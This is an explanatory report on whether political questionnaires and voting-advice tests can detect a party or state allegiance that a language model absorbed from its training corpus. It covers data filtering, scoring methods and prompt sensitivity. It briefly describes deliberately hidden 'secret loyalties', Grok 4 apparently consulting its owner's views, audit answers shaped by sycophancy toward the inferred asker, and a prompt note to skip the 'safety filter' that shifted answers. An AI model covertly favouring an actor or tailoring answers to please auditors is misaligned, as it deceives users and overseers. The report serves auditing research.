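# Can political-orientation tests reveal an allegiance that a language model learned from its training data?

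## What is corpus-induced allegiance, and why test for it by asking questions?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, called its training corpus, and the make-up of that corpus affects what the model writes about politics. Corpus-induced allegiance is a model's tendency to favour a particular party, state or leader because of what its corpus contained, lacked or repeated. National governments produce or influence many language models, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the fear that some governments may tilt these models toward the ruling party's positions.

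Researchers usually test a finished language model for political leanings by asking whether it agrees with statements on topics such as taxes or immigration, then scoring its answers. It is unclear whether these questions can reveal an allegiance that came from the corpus.

### How a corpus becomes a model

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers train the base model to behave like an assistant, using example dialogues, pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and often tasks that a program can check.

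Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented because the institute published the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of material chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, then a short stage on long documents, and finally post-training. Work on the base model used over 90% of the computing.

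Developers change the proportions of nearly all the text they collect before a model is trained on it. Olmo 3's web text began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering out spam, adult sites, documents of odd length and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. The team then used a program to sort these into 24 topics, including "Politics", and scored each document's quality by its resemblance to a set of approved examples, mostly explanatory answers and chatbot conversations.

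After selecting sources, developers give each one a mixture weight, which is its share of training. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), a paper on how developers choose these weights, notes that they substantially affect how well a model performs. For Olmo 3, computer code rose from about 1.5% of the tokens in the pool to 6.9% in the training mix, while ordinary web pages fell from 87% to 76%. To set the weights, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a range of test questions, and used the results to work out the best mixture. Within each web topic, the team then used the quality score to set how often each document was repeated. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which the bottom 40% of documents are left out and the top 5% appear seven times.

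### A tilt made of ordinary documents

Suppose a country has a governing party and an opposition. A developer finds 100,000 articles about its politics, half broadly sympathetic to the government and half critical. All are accurate, and none is extreme. Several critical newspapers block the programs that copy web pages, so the developer can't collect 20,000 of the critical articles. A quality filter then removes informal writing, including 10,000 critical blog posts and 5,000 sympathetic ones. Finally, the developer includes four copies of each of the highest-scoring documents. These are mostly polished reports from ministries and the public broadcaster, and 5,000 of them are sympathetic and 1,000 critical.

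The model is now trained on sympathetic text 60,000 times and critical text 23,000 times, which changes the ratio from one to one to about 2.6 to one. A fact-checker would still find no reason to remove any of the remaining articles. Because pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the training text, the model should give approving continuations of a sentence about the finance minister a higher probability than it would have under the original balance. Only experiments can show how much of that difference remains after post-training and whether anyone would notice it in an answer.

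Nobody in this story meant to help the governing party, and each step also happens in reality without a political purpose. Websites list which crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, they allow in a file called robots.txt, though compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Between 40 and 50% of the reputable sites disallowed CCBot, the crawler that gathers Common Crawl. The study classified sites by credibility, not party, and measured permissions, so it does not show what any corpus lost. It does show that many publishers opt out of AI crawling, presumably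 for business reasons.

The weighting step can have the same effect. The small-model trials for Olmo 3 scored each mixture on skills such as mathematics, code and question answering. The optimisation contained no term for political balance, so whatever weight "Politics" received was a by-product. The available text can also be tilted before any developer touches it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, for example, Waight, Yang and colleagues found articles coordinated by the Chinese state in an open training corpus. Some routine steps probably reduce a tilt. Removing near copies, for instance, should weaken the effect of one official text that hundreds of outlets reprint.

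### Orientation, favouritism and hidden loyalty

Discussions of "political bias" in language models tend to conflate several things that need different tests. Political orientation is a position on general axes such as left to right. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* defines ideology by the pattern of positions someone expresses, and notes that political scientists avoid the word "bias" because it presupposes a neutral point that nobody has defined well.

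Favouritism is directed at a named person or party, and in people it can differ from political orientation. Barber and Pope (2019) set out to show this with American voters in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* Donald Trump had made statements on both sides of a range of issues, so they could truthfully tell respondents that he held either a liberal or a conservative position. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology*, people's policy views were "quite malleable" when they heard that their party's leaders disagreed with them. Self-described conservative Republicans became more likely to endorse a liberal policy once they learned that Trump supported it.

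The same distinction applies to models. A left-leaning model will tend to agree with a left-wing party's proposals even if it has no attachment to that party. A model that favours a centrist governing party may give centrist answers to every policy question. An orientation test would then place it in the middle of the chart, and an auditor might call it balanced. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) assesses ideological tendency and bias toward political entities separately. In its experiments, models showed left-leaning or centrist tendencies and negative bias toward right-conservative parties. When the two align like this, it is hard to tell how much of the negative bias is toward the party itself and how much is toward its policies.

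Liking a leader is also different from liking how that leader governs. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) test models for authoritarianism, which they define by support for harm that an authority approves, compliance with authority, and strong commitment to traditional norms. They stress that this is not party-political conservatism. They argue that earlier measures, which asked about world leaders and role models, capture a model's associations with political figures rather than authoritarian behaviour in its writing.

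Corpus-induced allegiance differs from a secret loyalty, an idea Kwon and colleagues introduce in a position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, defines it more fully as a case where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a specific actor's interests, and operators, auditors and users do not know. Corpus-induced allegiance requires neither intent nor concealment. The summary also describes a case of favouritism that was apparently unplanned. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as unintended behaviour that emerged from the model's knowledge of its own origins.

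The categories can overlap, since someone might deliberately install a hidden loyalty through the corpus. But two developers who train on the same documents in the same way will end up with essentially the same model, whatever they intended. Questioning the model can therefore show at best that the favouritism exists, not whether anyone intended it.

### Why outsiders ask questions

Outsiders cannot directly examine the training data of most leading models for a tilt. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual scoring of AI companies on what they disclose, rated 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The companies averaged 15% for disclosing the properties of their training data. Eight scored zero, meaning they did not disclose the data's size or its mix of languages and subject areas, gave no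 outside party access, and did not describe the data well enough for anyone to rebuild it. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed.

Wan and colleagues say copyright lawsuits give companies one reason to keep their training data secret; Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. They do not think lawsuits fully explain the secrecy, because IBM earned every available point on training data under the same conditions. They attribute much of the difference to the companies' own choices.

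Publication alone would not solve the problem either, because the training data is too large for anyone to read in full. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is public and contains 3.87 billion documents. Reading one per minute without stopping would take more than 7,000 years. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) judged a complete analysis infeasible, so they classified a random sample of about 500,000 documents by political leaning.

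That leaves behavioural tests, which examine only a model's outputs. They are cheap to run and work on any model that will answer a question, even if its maker discloses nothing. But Ceron and colleagues point out that research on outputs alone cannot identify where a political opinion came from. The assistant that an outsider questions has been through both pretraining and post-training, and either could have produced the answer.

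### What a test result can mean

Reliability is how far a test gives the same result when only irrelevant details change. For example, a political test should give a model the same score when somebody shuffles the answer options. Validity is how far a test measures what its users take it to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. If a clinic screens visitors for infection with a thermometer that hangs beside a radiator and always reads 38 degrees, the readings are consistent but don't show who is infected. Researchers have borrowed many questionnaires from human psychology, and Einwiller and colleagues warn that these usually lack validation for language models.

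Detection power is the probability that a test flags a real case of a given size. A clinic's temperature check, for example, will nearly always flag a high fever but will often miss a slight one. A false positive is a flag where nothing is wrong, as when the check flags a healthy visitor who is warm from running up the stairs.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 visitors have an infection, and that the thermometer flags 90 of them along with 45 (5%) of the 900 healthy visitors. Two thirds of those flagged are infected. Of the 865 it doesn't flag, only 10 are infected, so a clean reading lowers a visitor's chance of infection from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose the infection is mild and the thermometer catches only 20 of the 100 cases. Then 80 of the 935 visitors it doesn't flag are infected. A clean reading now lowers the chance only from 10% to 8.6%, so it provides almost no information.

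If the error rates are known, one can at least correct the total. Einwiller and colleagues do this where a language model, acting as judge, labels other models' answers as authoritarian or not. They estimate the true share *p* from the observed share *p̂*:

*p* = (*p̂* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of real cases that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of other answers that it flags by mistake. The first thermometer flagged 13.5% of visitors, and (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives the correct 10%. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which of the flagged visitors are ill. It also requires someone to have checked the instrument against known cases, which is difficult for allegiance because nobody has confirmed one in any commercial model's corpus.

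Even if a model's answers do favour a party, the cause could be the corpus, post-training or the phrasing of the questions, so an auditor has to ask how much the result shows about the corpus. If the answers show no preference, the auditor has to ask whether the test would have detected a tilt like the one in the invented country, which was 2.6 to one and involved no false sentences.

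## How do the tests turn answers into a political position?

A researcher gives a language model a political score by putting a statement into a prompt (the text the model receives), reading the model's answer, converting it to a number, and combining the numbers from many statements. Researchers carry out each step differently, which affects how large a model's political tilt must be to change its score.

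### The questionnaires

The best-known test is the Political Compass Test (PCT), a free online quiz that dates from around 2000 and has 62 statements. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) counts 7 statements on the respondent's country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. Two examples are "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10.

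The PCT is popular with researchers but has a weak scientific basis. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object that its makers have published little about how they wrote or tested the statements, and that some statements are loaded or irrelevant, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things." They therefore added political questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades.

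Voting advice applications deal with concrete policy proposals. Smartvote, the main one in Switzerland, had 75 questions for the 2023 national election, including one on whether the country should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. On a standard question, "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Smartvote's *Description de la méthode* (2026) also lists questions about general values, with seven options, and about public spending, with five. Some applications offer a middle position on every question. EU&I, which covers European elections, codes "neutral" as 50 and leaves "no opinion" out of the calculation.

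These applications let a researcher compare a model with real politicians, because candidates fill in the same questionnaire. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave the Smartvote questionnaire to 72 models, kept the 66 that answered enough questions, and compared them with 184 members of the Swiss National Council.

Opinion surveys let researchers compare a model's answers with the public's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each poll typically had thousands of respondents, so the researchers could estimate how the whole US population and 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65, would answer each question.

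Test makers can also use survey data to decide how much each question should count. Pew Research Center's *How we placed you* describes a quiz that places people between the two American parties. Pew used a 2016 survey to estimate how strongly each answer predicted whether someone was a Republican or a Democrat, and used those estimates as weights. The makers of the PCT have not published their weights.

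### Reading an answer

A typical prompt contains a question such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition", the statement, the answer options and sometimes an instruction to choose one. Without that instruction, many models don't choose. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models without it in January 2024. The model that chose most often picked a single option for 75.8% of the PCT statements, and four models never did. In a sample of 100 answers that the test could not score, 63 gave arguments for both sides, which is a reasonable reply to a political question.

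Most researchers use a forced choice. Of the 12 earlier Political Compass Test studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one option. Barmettler told each model to reply with one of Smartvote's four labels and nothing else, then used a program to find the label in the reply. If the program found none, Barmettler entered the midpoint, 50, so a model that declined to answer appeared moderate on that question. However, he found that the models' overall position stayed left of the parliamentary average whichever value he entered for missing answers.

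A second method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens instead of its written reply. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) end the prompt where the answer should come, take the model's probabilities for the four option labels (A, B, C and D, for example), and rescale them to add up to 100%. Santurkar and colleagues do much the same, but treat "refused" as a separate result. This method captures degrees of preference that a single label hides, but rescaling hides how likely the model was to pick any label at all. If the four labels together have only 2% of the probability because the most likely next token begins a refusal, the model looks just as decided after rescaling as one that was certain to pick a label.

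The third method lets the model write freely and classifies the text afterwards. Faulborn and colleagues collected 88,110 responses from 11 models and sorted them into "agree", "disagree", "neutral" and "unrelated". An off-the-shelf classifier performed poorly, so they trained it further on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled by hand. When they checked it against 264 answers labelled by two people, it reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means that it labels every answer correctly. To reach that score, they had to discard every answer on which the classifier was less than 90% confident, about a third of the data. Hedged answers are probably harder to classify than blunt ones, so the remaining answers may look more decided than the full set.

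To get a PCT score, the researcher then has to convert the text into one of the four options. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) gives each answer a stance score from −10 to 10 and uses a threshold to separate strong answers from mild ones. Debevc and colleagues have the model convert its own answer. After it has written the answer, they add a cue such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities of the four labels. Where the text stated a clear position, the label matched it in 95.0% of cases overall, but in only 75.3% for the smallest model.

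Some researchers use an LLM judge, a separate language model that labels the answers. Debevc and colleagues found that automated judges agreed with one another about an answer's broad stance but not about subtler qualities, such as how direct it was. This makes a slight political tilt harder to detect, because it might appear in emphasis or tone while the stated position stays the same.

### Combining the answers

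Agreement can point in either political direction, depending on the statement, so a scoring formula needs to include the direction of each item. Ceron and colleagues, whose study of training data appeared in the previous section, also measured the models' own stances, using 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. For a policy *p* and a model *m*, they calculate:

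Stance(*p*, *m*) = (1/|*J*ₚ|) Σ *a*ₚ,ⱼ · *r*ₘ,ⱼ

Here *J*ₚ is the set of statements the model answered that relate to the policy. The direction *a* is 1 if agreeing with statement *j* supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. The response *r* runs from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree). The stance is the average of direction times response over these statements.

Suppose three statements measure support for a larger welfare state. A model mostly agrees that childcare should be free (0.8), somewhat disagrees that unemployment benefit should be cut (−0.5), and slightly disagrees that more public housing should be built (−0.1). The second statement has direction −1, so it contributes +0.5. The stance is (0.8 + 0.5 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.4, which is moderate support. To get steadier responses, Ceron and colleagues gave the model 72 versions of each statement, including negated ones, and sampled 30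 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement.

Faulborn and colleagues calculate a left-right score in a similar way. They take the share of left-wing statements a model agrees with, minus the share it disagrees with, and do the same for right-wing statements. They then subtract the left result from the right and halve the difference, which gives a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sets and therefore 0 overall.

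Voting advice applications instead calculate how close two sets of answers are. In Smartvote's own example, a voter answers "yes" to four questions and a candidate answers "no", "rather no", "rather yes" and "yes". The differences are 100, 75, 25 and 0, which add up to 200 out of a possible 400, so the match is 50%. According to Smartvote's *Voting recommendation* page, the platform used a different formula until 2025: the square root of the sum of the squared differences, known as Euclidean distance. Dividing that by its own maximum would give the same pair a match of only 36%. Barmettler averages the squared differences without taking the root:

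Agreement = 100 × (1 − mean[(*a*_model − *a*_party)²] / 100²)

This would put the match at 59%. Barmettler found that squared and plain differences ranked the parties in almost the same order for each model, so the formula affects the percentage more than the ranking. But *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), which used Smartvote data to study how someone might manipulate such a platform, found that changing settings such as the matching method shifted how often the platform recommended a party by up to 105%. Hand-picking the questions could raise a party's share of recommendations by more than 261%.

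Barmettler also drew a map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of answers varies most. He based the map on the answers of members of parliament alone, then placed the models on it. The average model landed nearest to two parties around the centre, the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. On the agreement formula, however, the models generally matched the Social Democrats and Greens best. Both results come from the same answers, so which party is closest to a model depends partly on how the researcher summarises them.

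People give different answers to the same survey question, so comparing a model with the public means comparing whole distributions of answers. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting along the answer scale that would turn the model's distribution into the human one. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. The distance is one step if the model always answers "a fair amount" and three steps if it always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by the largest possible one, subtract the result from 1 and average over all questions, so that 1 means a perfect match. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) applies the same distance to newer models.

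The differences between groups on this scale are small. For text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model with post-training, the match was 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative Americans. For ada, a small base model from the same company, it was 0.798 and 0.811. The later model matched liberals better than very conservative Americans, but it matched both groups less closely than ada did. One reason may be that its answers varied too little. For example, it put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden, which Santurkar and colleagues cite as a case of a model expressing only the dominant view of certain groups.

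### How the Political Compass weighs its statements

Because the PCT's scoring rule is secret, researchers have to reconstruct it. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used a reconstruction with 17 economic and 45 social statements. It calculates the score on each axis from the sum of the weighted answers, a fixed offset (0.38 for economic, 2.41 for social) and a divisor (8.0 and 19.5) that fits the score to the scale.

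Debevc and colleagues produced a new reconstruction in 2026. They submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and recorded the coordinates it returned. They then used 322 of these sets to fit a linear model, in which each answer adds a fixed amount to the score. On the other 50, the model's typical error was about 0.003 points on a 20-point scale, so it is accurate enough to replace the website.

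They found that 18 statements affect only the economic axis and 43 affect only the social axis. The remaining statement, which says that a free market requires limits on monopolies by multinationals, has no effect. They confirmed this by changing the answer on the website and getting the same coordinates. Their version differs from the earlier one on only one other statement.

Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. Each economic answer counts for more because both axes are 20 points long, but the economic axis has only 18 statements and the social axis has 43 (18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 are both about 20).

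Suppose a model has an economic score of −2.0, which is moderately left-wing. If two of its economic answers flip from the left-wing extreme to the right-wing one and the other 60 answers stay the same, the score rises by 2 × 1.11 = 2.22 on average, to +0.22, which is slightly right of centre. Statements have different weights, so the shift could range from 1.50 points for two of the lightest to 2.76 for two of the heaviest. Two flips on the social axis would move the social score by only 0.94. If the two economic answers flipped in opposite political directions, the economic score would hardly change.

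A score also varies more by chance when a few answers carry large weights, because random errors cancel out better across many small contributions. Debevc and colleagues calculate that random answers would produce a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, which means standard deviations, or typical distances from the average, of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. A single test in which a model guesses every answer could therefore easily place it two points to the left or right. Changes in the wording of the prompt add more variance.

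How much a small change in the model moves its score depends on how the researcher reads the answers. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to "strongly agree" and 40% to "strongly disagree" on an average economic statement. If training on slanted text reduces the 60% to 55%, a score based on probabilities moves by 0.06 points, while a score based on the likeliest label doesn't move. If the figure falls to 45%, the first score moves by 0.17 points and the second by the full 1.11. Scoring only the likeliest label can therefore miss a slight tilt completely or greatly exaggerate it, depending on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

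### What a score near the centre means

A model can score near (0, 0) on the PCT by giving moderate answers throughout, by giving strong answers that cancel out (for example, favouring both high tariffs and low taxes), or by giving answers that have nothing to do with the statements. The coordinate alone does not distinguish these cases.

Picking a certain letter, or whichever option comes first, is common enough in small models that researchers correct for it. Debevc and colleagues reverse the order of the answers, the order of the letters, and both, then average the results. This puts a model that only follows position or letters at the origin. Without this step, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about (0.0, +4.36) and looks distinctly authoritarian. Its economic score is about zero because agreement points left for half of the economic statements and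 right for the other half, so a constant answer cancels out. The social statements split 31 to 12, so a constant answer shifts the social score.

To see how individual answers produce a central score, Debevc and colleagues also measured how often a model's most likely answer was one of the two "strongly" options, and how often it pointed in the left-wing or libertarian direction that earlier studies had found to be typical. They call the second measure directional agreement. Chance is 0.50 for both. The results below are for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The labels 1B and 27B mean one billion and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

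| Model and instruction | Share of "strongly" answers (economic / social) | Directional agreement (economic / social) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no role | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no role | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to be a centrist | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.71 |

The smallest model lands near the origin because its answers point left about as often as right, although nearly four in five of them are "strongly" agree or disagree. It was apparently not responding to the content of the statements in any consistent way. Firm but mixed views could also produce this pattern, but that explanation is less likely because the model's directional agreement stayed at 0.50 in every political role it was given, while the 27B model reached 0.84 and 0.94 when told to be a left-wing libertarian. Telling the 27B model to be a centrist mostly made its answers milder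 and left their direction much the same.

Other scores have the same ambiguity. Ceron and colleagues interpret a stance near 0 as a sign that the model swings between agreeing and disagreeing with a statement. But their formula also averages over statements, so a model that firmly supports half of the measures in a policy area and firmly opposes the rest would also get 0. An auditor would need the scores for individual statements to distinguish the two cases.

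Even a model that consistently gives moderate answers is central only relative to the test's reference point. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that (0, 0) on the PCT matches the average opinion of any present-day public, and as far as they know, the test's makers have not substantially revised the statements or weights since 2001. On Barmettler's map, the centre is the average position of the Swiss members of parliament who answered the questionnaire, so it would move if voters elected a different parliament.

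## Does a model get the same score when wording, format or language changes?

A model usually stays on the same side of the chart when politically irrelevant details of a test change, such as when a word in the question is replaced with a synonym. But its position often moves by a few tenths of a point, and sometimes by two points or more, so a training corpus's effect on the score would be hard to notice if it were of similar size.

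### Small changes of wording

Of the 12 PCT studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed in early 2024, only three had checked whether results held when the prompt was changed, not just repeated. The wording used to force a choice also made a difference. The researchers tried four instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers under any of them. The Llama 2 models chose an answer under the plain instructions but stopped choosing when the instructions included threats, while one Mistral model always chose.

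They then wrote ten versions of the prompt, changing only the opening question, for example from "What is your opinion on the following proposition" to "What is your view". They tested these on the two models that complied most often, with randomness switched off. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when they asked how it "perceives" the statements and (−3.2, −4.4) when they told it to state its opinion. Mistral 7B's score moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Each gap is about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT's own 2020 chart.

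Some answers contradicted each other. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout, and many statements got the same answer every time.

Rewording the statement, like rewording the question, can change a model's answer. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) automatically generated 50 paraphrases of each of seven Smartvote statements. Llama 3.1 8B rejected the claim that "innocent individuals" need not fear state security measures, but accepted it when the statement described "a person who has not committed any crime".

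Faulborn and colleagues combined ten prompt openings with three versions of each statement: the original, a paraphrase, and a statement of the opposite political view. Post-trained models scored on the left under all ten openings, although GPT-3.5's score varied considerably. Base models were much less stable. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored as moderately left-wing after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing after "Please respond to the provided statement". The post-trained version scored as left-wing with the second prompt.

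It is hard to trace a political leaning to the training corpus with a questionnaire. Of the models a questionnaire can test, base models are the closest to the corpus, but their scores depend heavily on the prompt. Post-trained models give steadier scores, but the positions they express may have come from post-training.

Some of this variation is not error, because rewording a statement can change its meaning. One of Faulborn and colleagues' statements favours a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. Its "opposite" is that it is crucial to have a democratic leader who works cohesively with parliament. Someone who distrusts powerful leaders of any kind could reject both without contradicting themselves.

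Haller and colleagues propose a bias score that was more stable across paraphrases than the model's answers to the question alone. They show the model one Swiss member of parliament's answers to 60 questions, ask it to predict that person's answer to another question, and repeat this for up to 192 members. The score is the average probability of "yes" minus the share of members who answered "yes". The method also works on many base models. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, overestimated support for having one parent stay at home by 21 percentage points before post-training and underestimated it by 26.5 points afterwards. However, the score measures how the model misjudges a particular group of people, which may differ from the position it takes when a user asks for its view.

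### Order and format

Large models can also favour an answer because of its letter or its place in the list. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which covers facts such as sex, income and health insurance. They put the answers in many orders and measured "A-bias", the probability that a model picks the answer labelled A minus the probability expected if it had no preference among labels. With two options, a model that picks A 80% of the time has an A-bias of 0.3. Every model had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

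Once the researchers averaged over all the orders, the base models were about equally likely to choose each option, whatever the question. The post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question. On average, though, the models' answers were no closer to the census results than to a uniform distribution.

When models are compared with social groups, a model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers will most resemble the group whose answers are most evenly spread, even if it has learned nothing about that group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys as well. It may explain why ada, the small base model in Santurkar and colleagues' study, matched liberals and very conservative Americans about equally well.

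Randomising the order corrects this bias, but other features of the format still affect the score. Faulborn and colleagues found that asking for a rating from 1 to 5 shifted scores far more than their other openings did. Debevc and colleagues found that reminding a model that it was taking a political test usually moved it slightly toward the centre. A note telling it to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a larger effect. When models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this note moved the social score toward authoritarianism by 0.59 to 3.12 points in all 12 model variants. It also added an average of 1.22 points, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), to agreement with the claim that a one-party state is more efficient. The note is more than a minor change of wording, but its effect shows that a prompt meant to overcome a model's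 caution can change the result considerably.

Letting a model reason before it answers can make its score more consistent but also shift it. Debevc and colleagues compared Qwen 3, a family of models from Alibaba, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the social score varied 56% as much across prompts as it did without (the median of 24 comparisons), and the economic score moved left by 0.33 points on average. The two modes also used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Röttger and colleagues found that many answers changed when models answered in their own words. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports a large shift when the prompt identifies the asker as a conservative Republican.

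### Uncertainty and prompt sensitivity

A prompt configuration is one combination of wording, language, answer format and option order. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, and sampled 300 configurations for each model, political role and level of numerical precision. There were up to 134,400 possible configurations, so they used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of trials evenly over the options for each feature. Each language appeared about 21 times in a set of 300, and each answer format about 75 times.

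They then divided the variance of a score *C* into two parts, where *s* is a prompt configuration:

Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*])

The first part, response entropy, measures how much the score would vary if the researcher repeated the same prompt and the model sampled its answers from its own probabilities. The second part, prompt sensitivity, measures how much the average score differs between configurations.

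Many studies remove random variation between runs of the same prompt by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the score becomes repeatable. However, Debevc and colleagues found that the total variation in the larger models' scores stayed roughly flat as they changed the temperature. At low temperatures, more of that variation came from changes in the prompt.

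For example, suppose a model has two possible answers to one economic statement, and their scores are 1.11 points apart, the average difference between the extreme answers on the economic axis. The model chooses the left-wing answer with a probability of 55% under one wording and 45% under another. The researcher uses each wording half the time.

| How the model picks its answer | Variance within a wording | Variance between wordings | Total |
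|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by its probabilities | 0.305 | 0.003 | 0.308 |
| Always the likelier answer | 0 | 0.308 | 0.308 |

With greedy decoding, the model gives the same answer every time to one wording and the opposite answer every time to the other, even though it is close to undecided in both cases. A researcher who repeats only one wording may conclude that the model has a firm view, so repeating a prompt at temperature zero is a poor test of reliability. Röttger and colleagues also used temperature zero, so small changes in probability may have caused some of the large jumps they observed.

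Debevc and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring the probabilities directly and averaging over the configurations. With so many trials, almost every feature of the prompt had a statistically significant effect on the larger models, so effect size is more informative than significance. Changing the language had one of the largest effects, often shifting scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Lower numerical precision, which developers use to save memory, had the smallest effect on the four largest models.

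### Language

Gurgurov and colleagues found that scores for Aya Expanse, a family of multilingual models, varied little between paraphrases in the same language but substantially between languages. Among all the models they tested, larger models' scores differed significantly between more pairs of languages. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Means Left* that the prompt's language also affected results on Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting advice application.

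The effect of changing the language varies greatly from model to model. Barmettler asked models how they would vote on 48 Swiss referendums, using the government's official texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the referendums, and Mistral Large did so on 50%. Mistral voted "yes" 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions it refused to answer. Counting those refusals as "no" would lower the figure to about 48%.

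Text in different languages comes from different publishers and governments, so a corpus could favour a state in one language and not in another. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a prompt's language makes a model rely more on the evidence and framings common in that language's part of the corpus. If so, differences in score between languages are not just noise, because they partly reflect the corpus from which a model could learn an allegiance.

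Debevc and colleagues see little evidence for the corpus explanation in their data. Models arranged the political roles in roughly the same way in every language, and the whole pattern shifted by a fraction of a point. Slovenian and Persian could shift it about as much as French or German. The researchers attribute the shifts to a combination of translation, uneven learning of political concepts across languages, and post-training centred on English. Barmettler's results do not support the corpus explanation either. The gaps between a model's German and French answers did not follow the gaps between German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss voters, but with 48 votes the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a modest relationship.

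Differences between languages may be more politically specific when questions concern loyalty to a state, which neither study asked about directly. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four models in three languages on ten claims connected with Russian state narratives. The models differed most from one another in Russian. With one Russian prompt, a Gemma model gave only 35% probability to the position that Ukrainians and Russians have distinct national identities. Answers about the killings at Bucha were much more stable, so the effect depended on the claim as well as the language.

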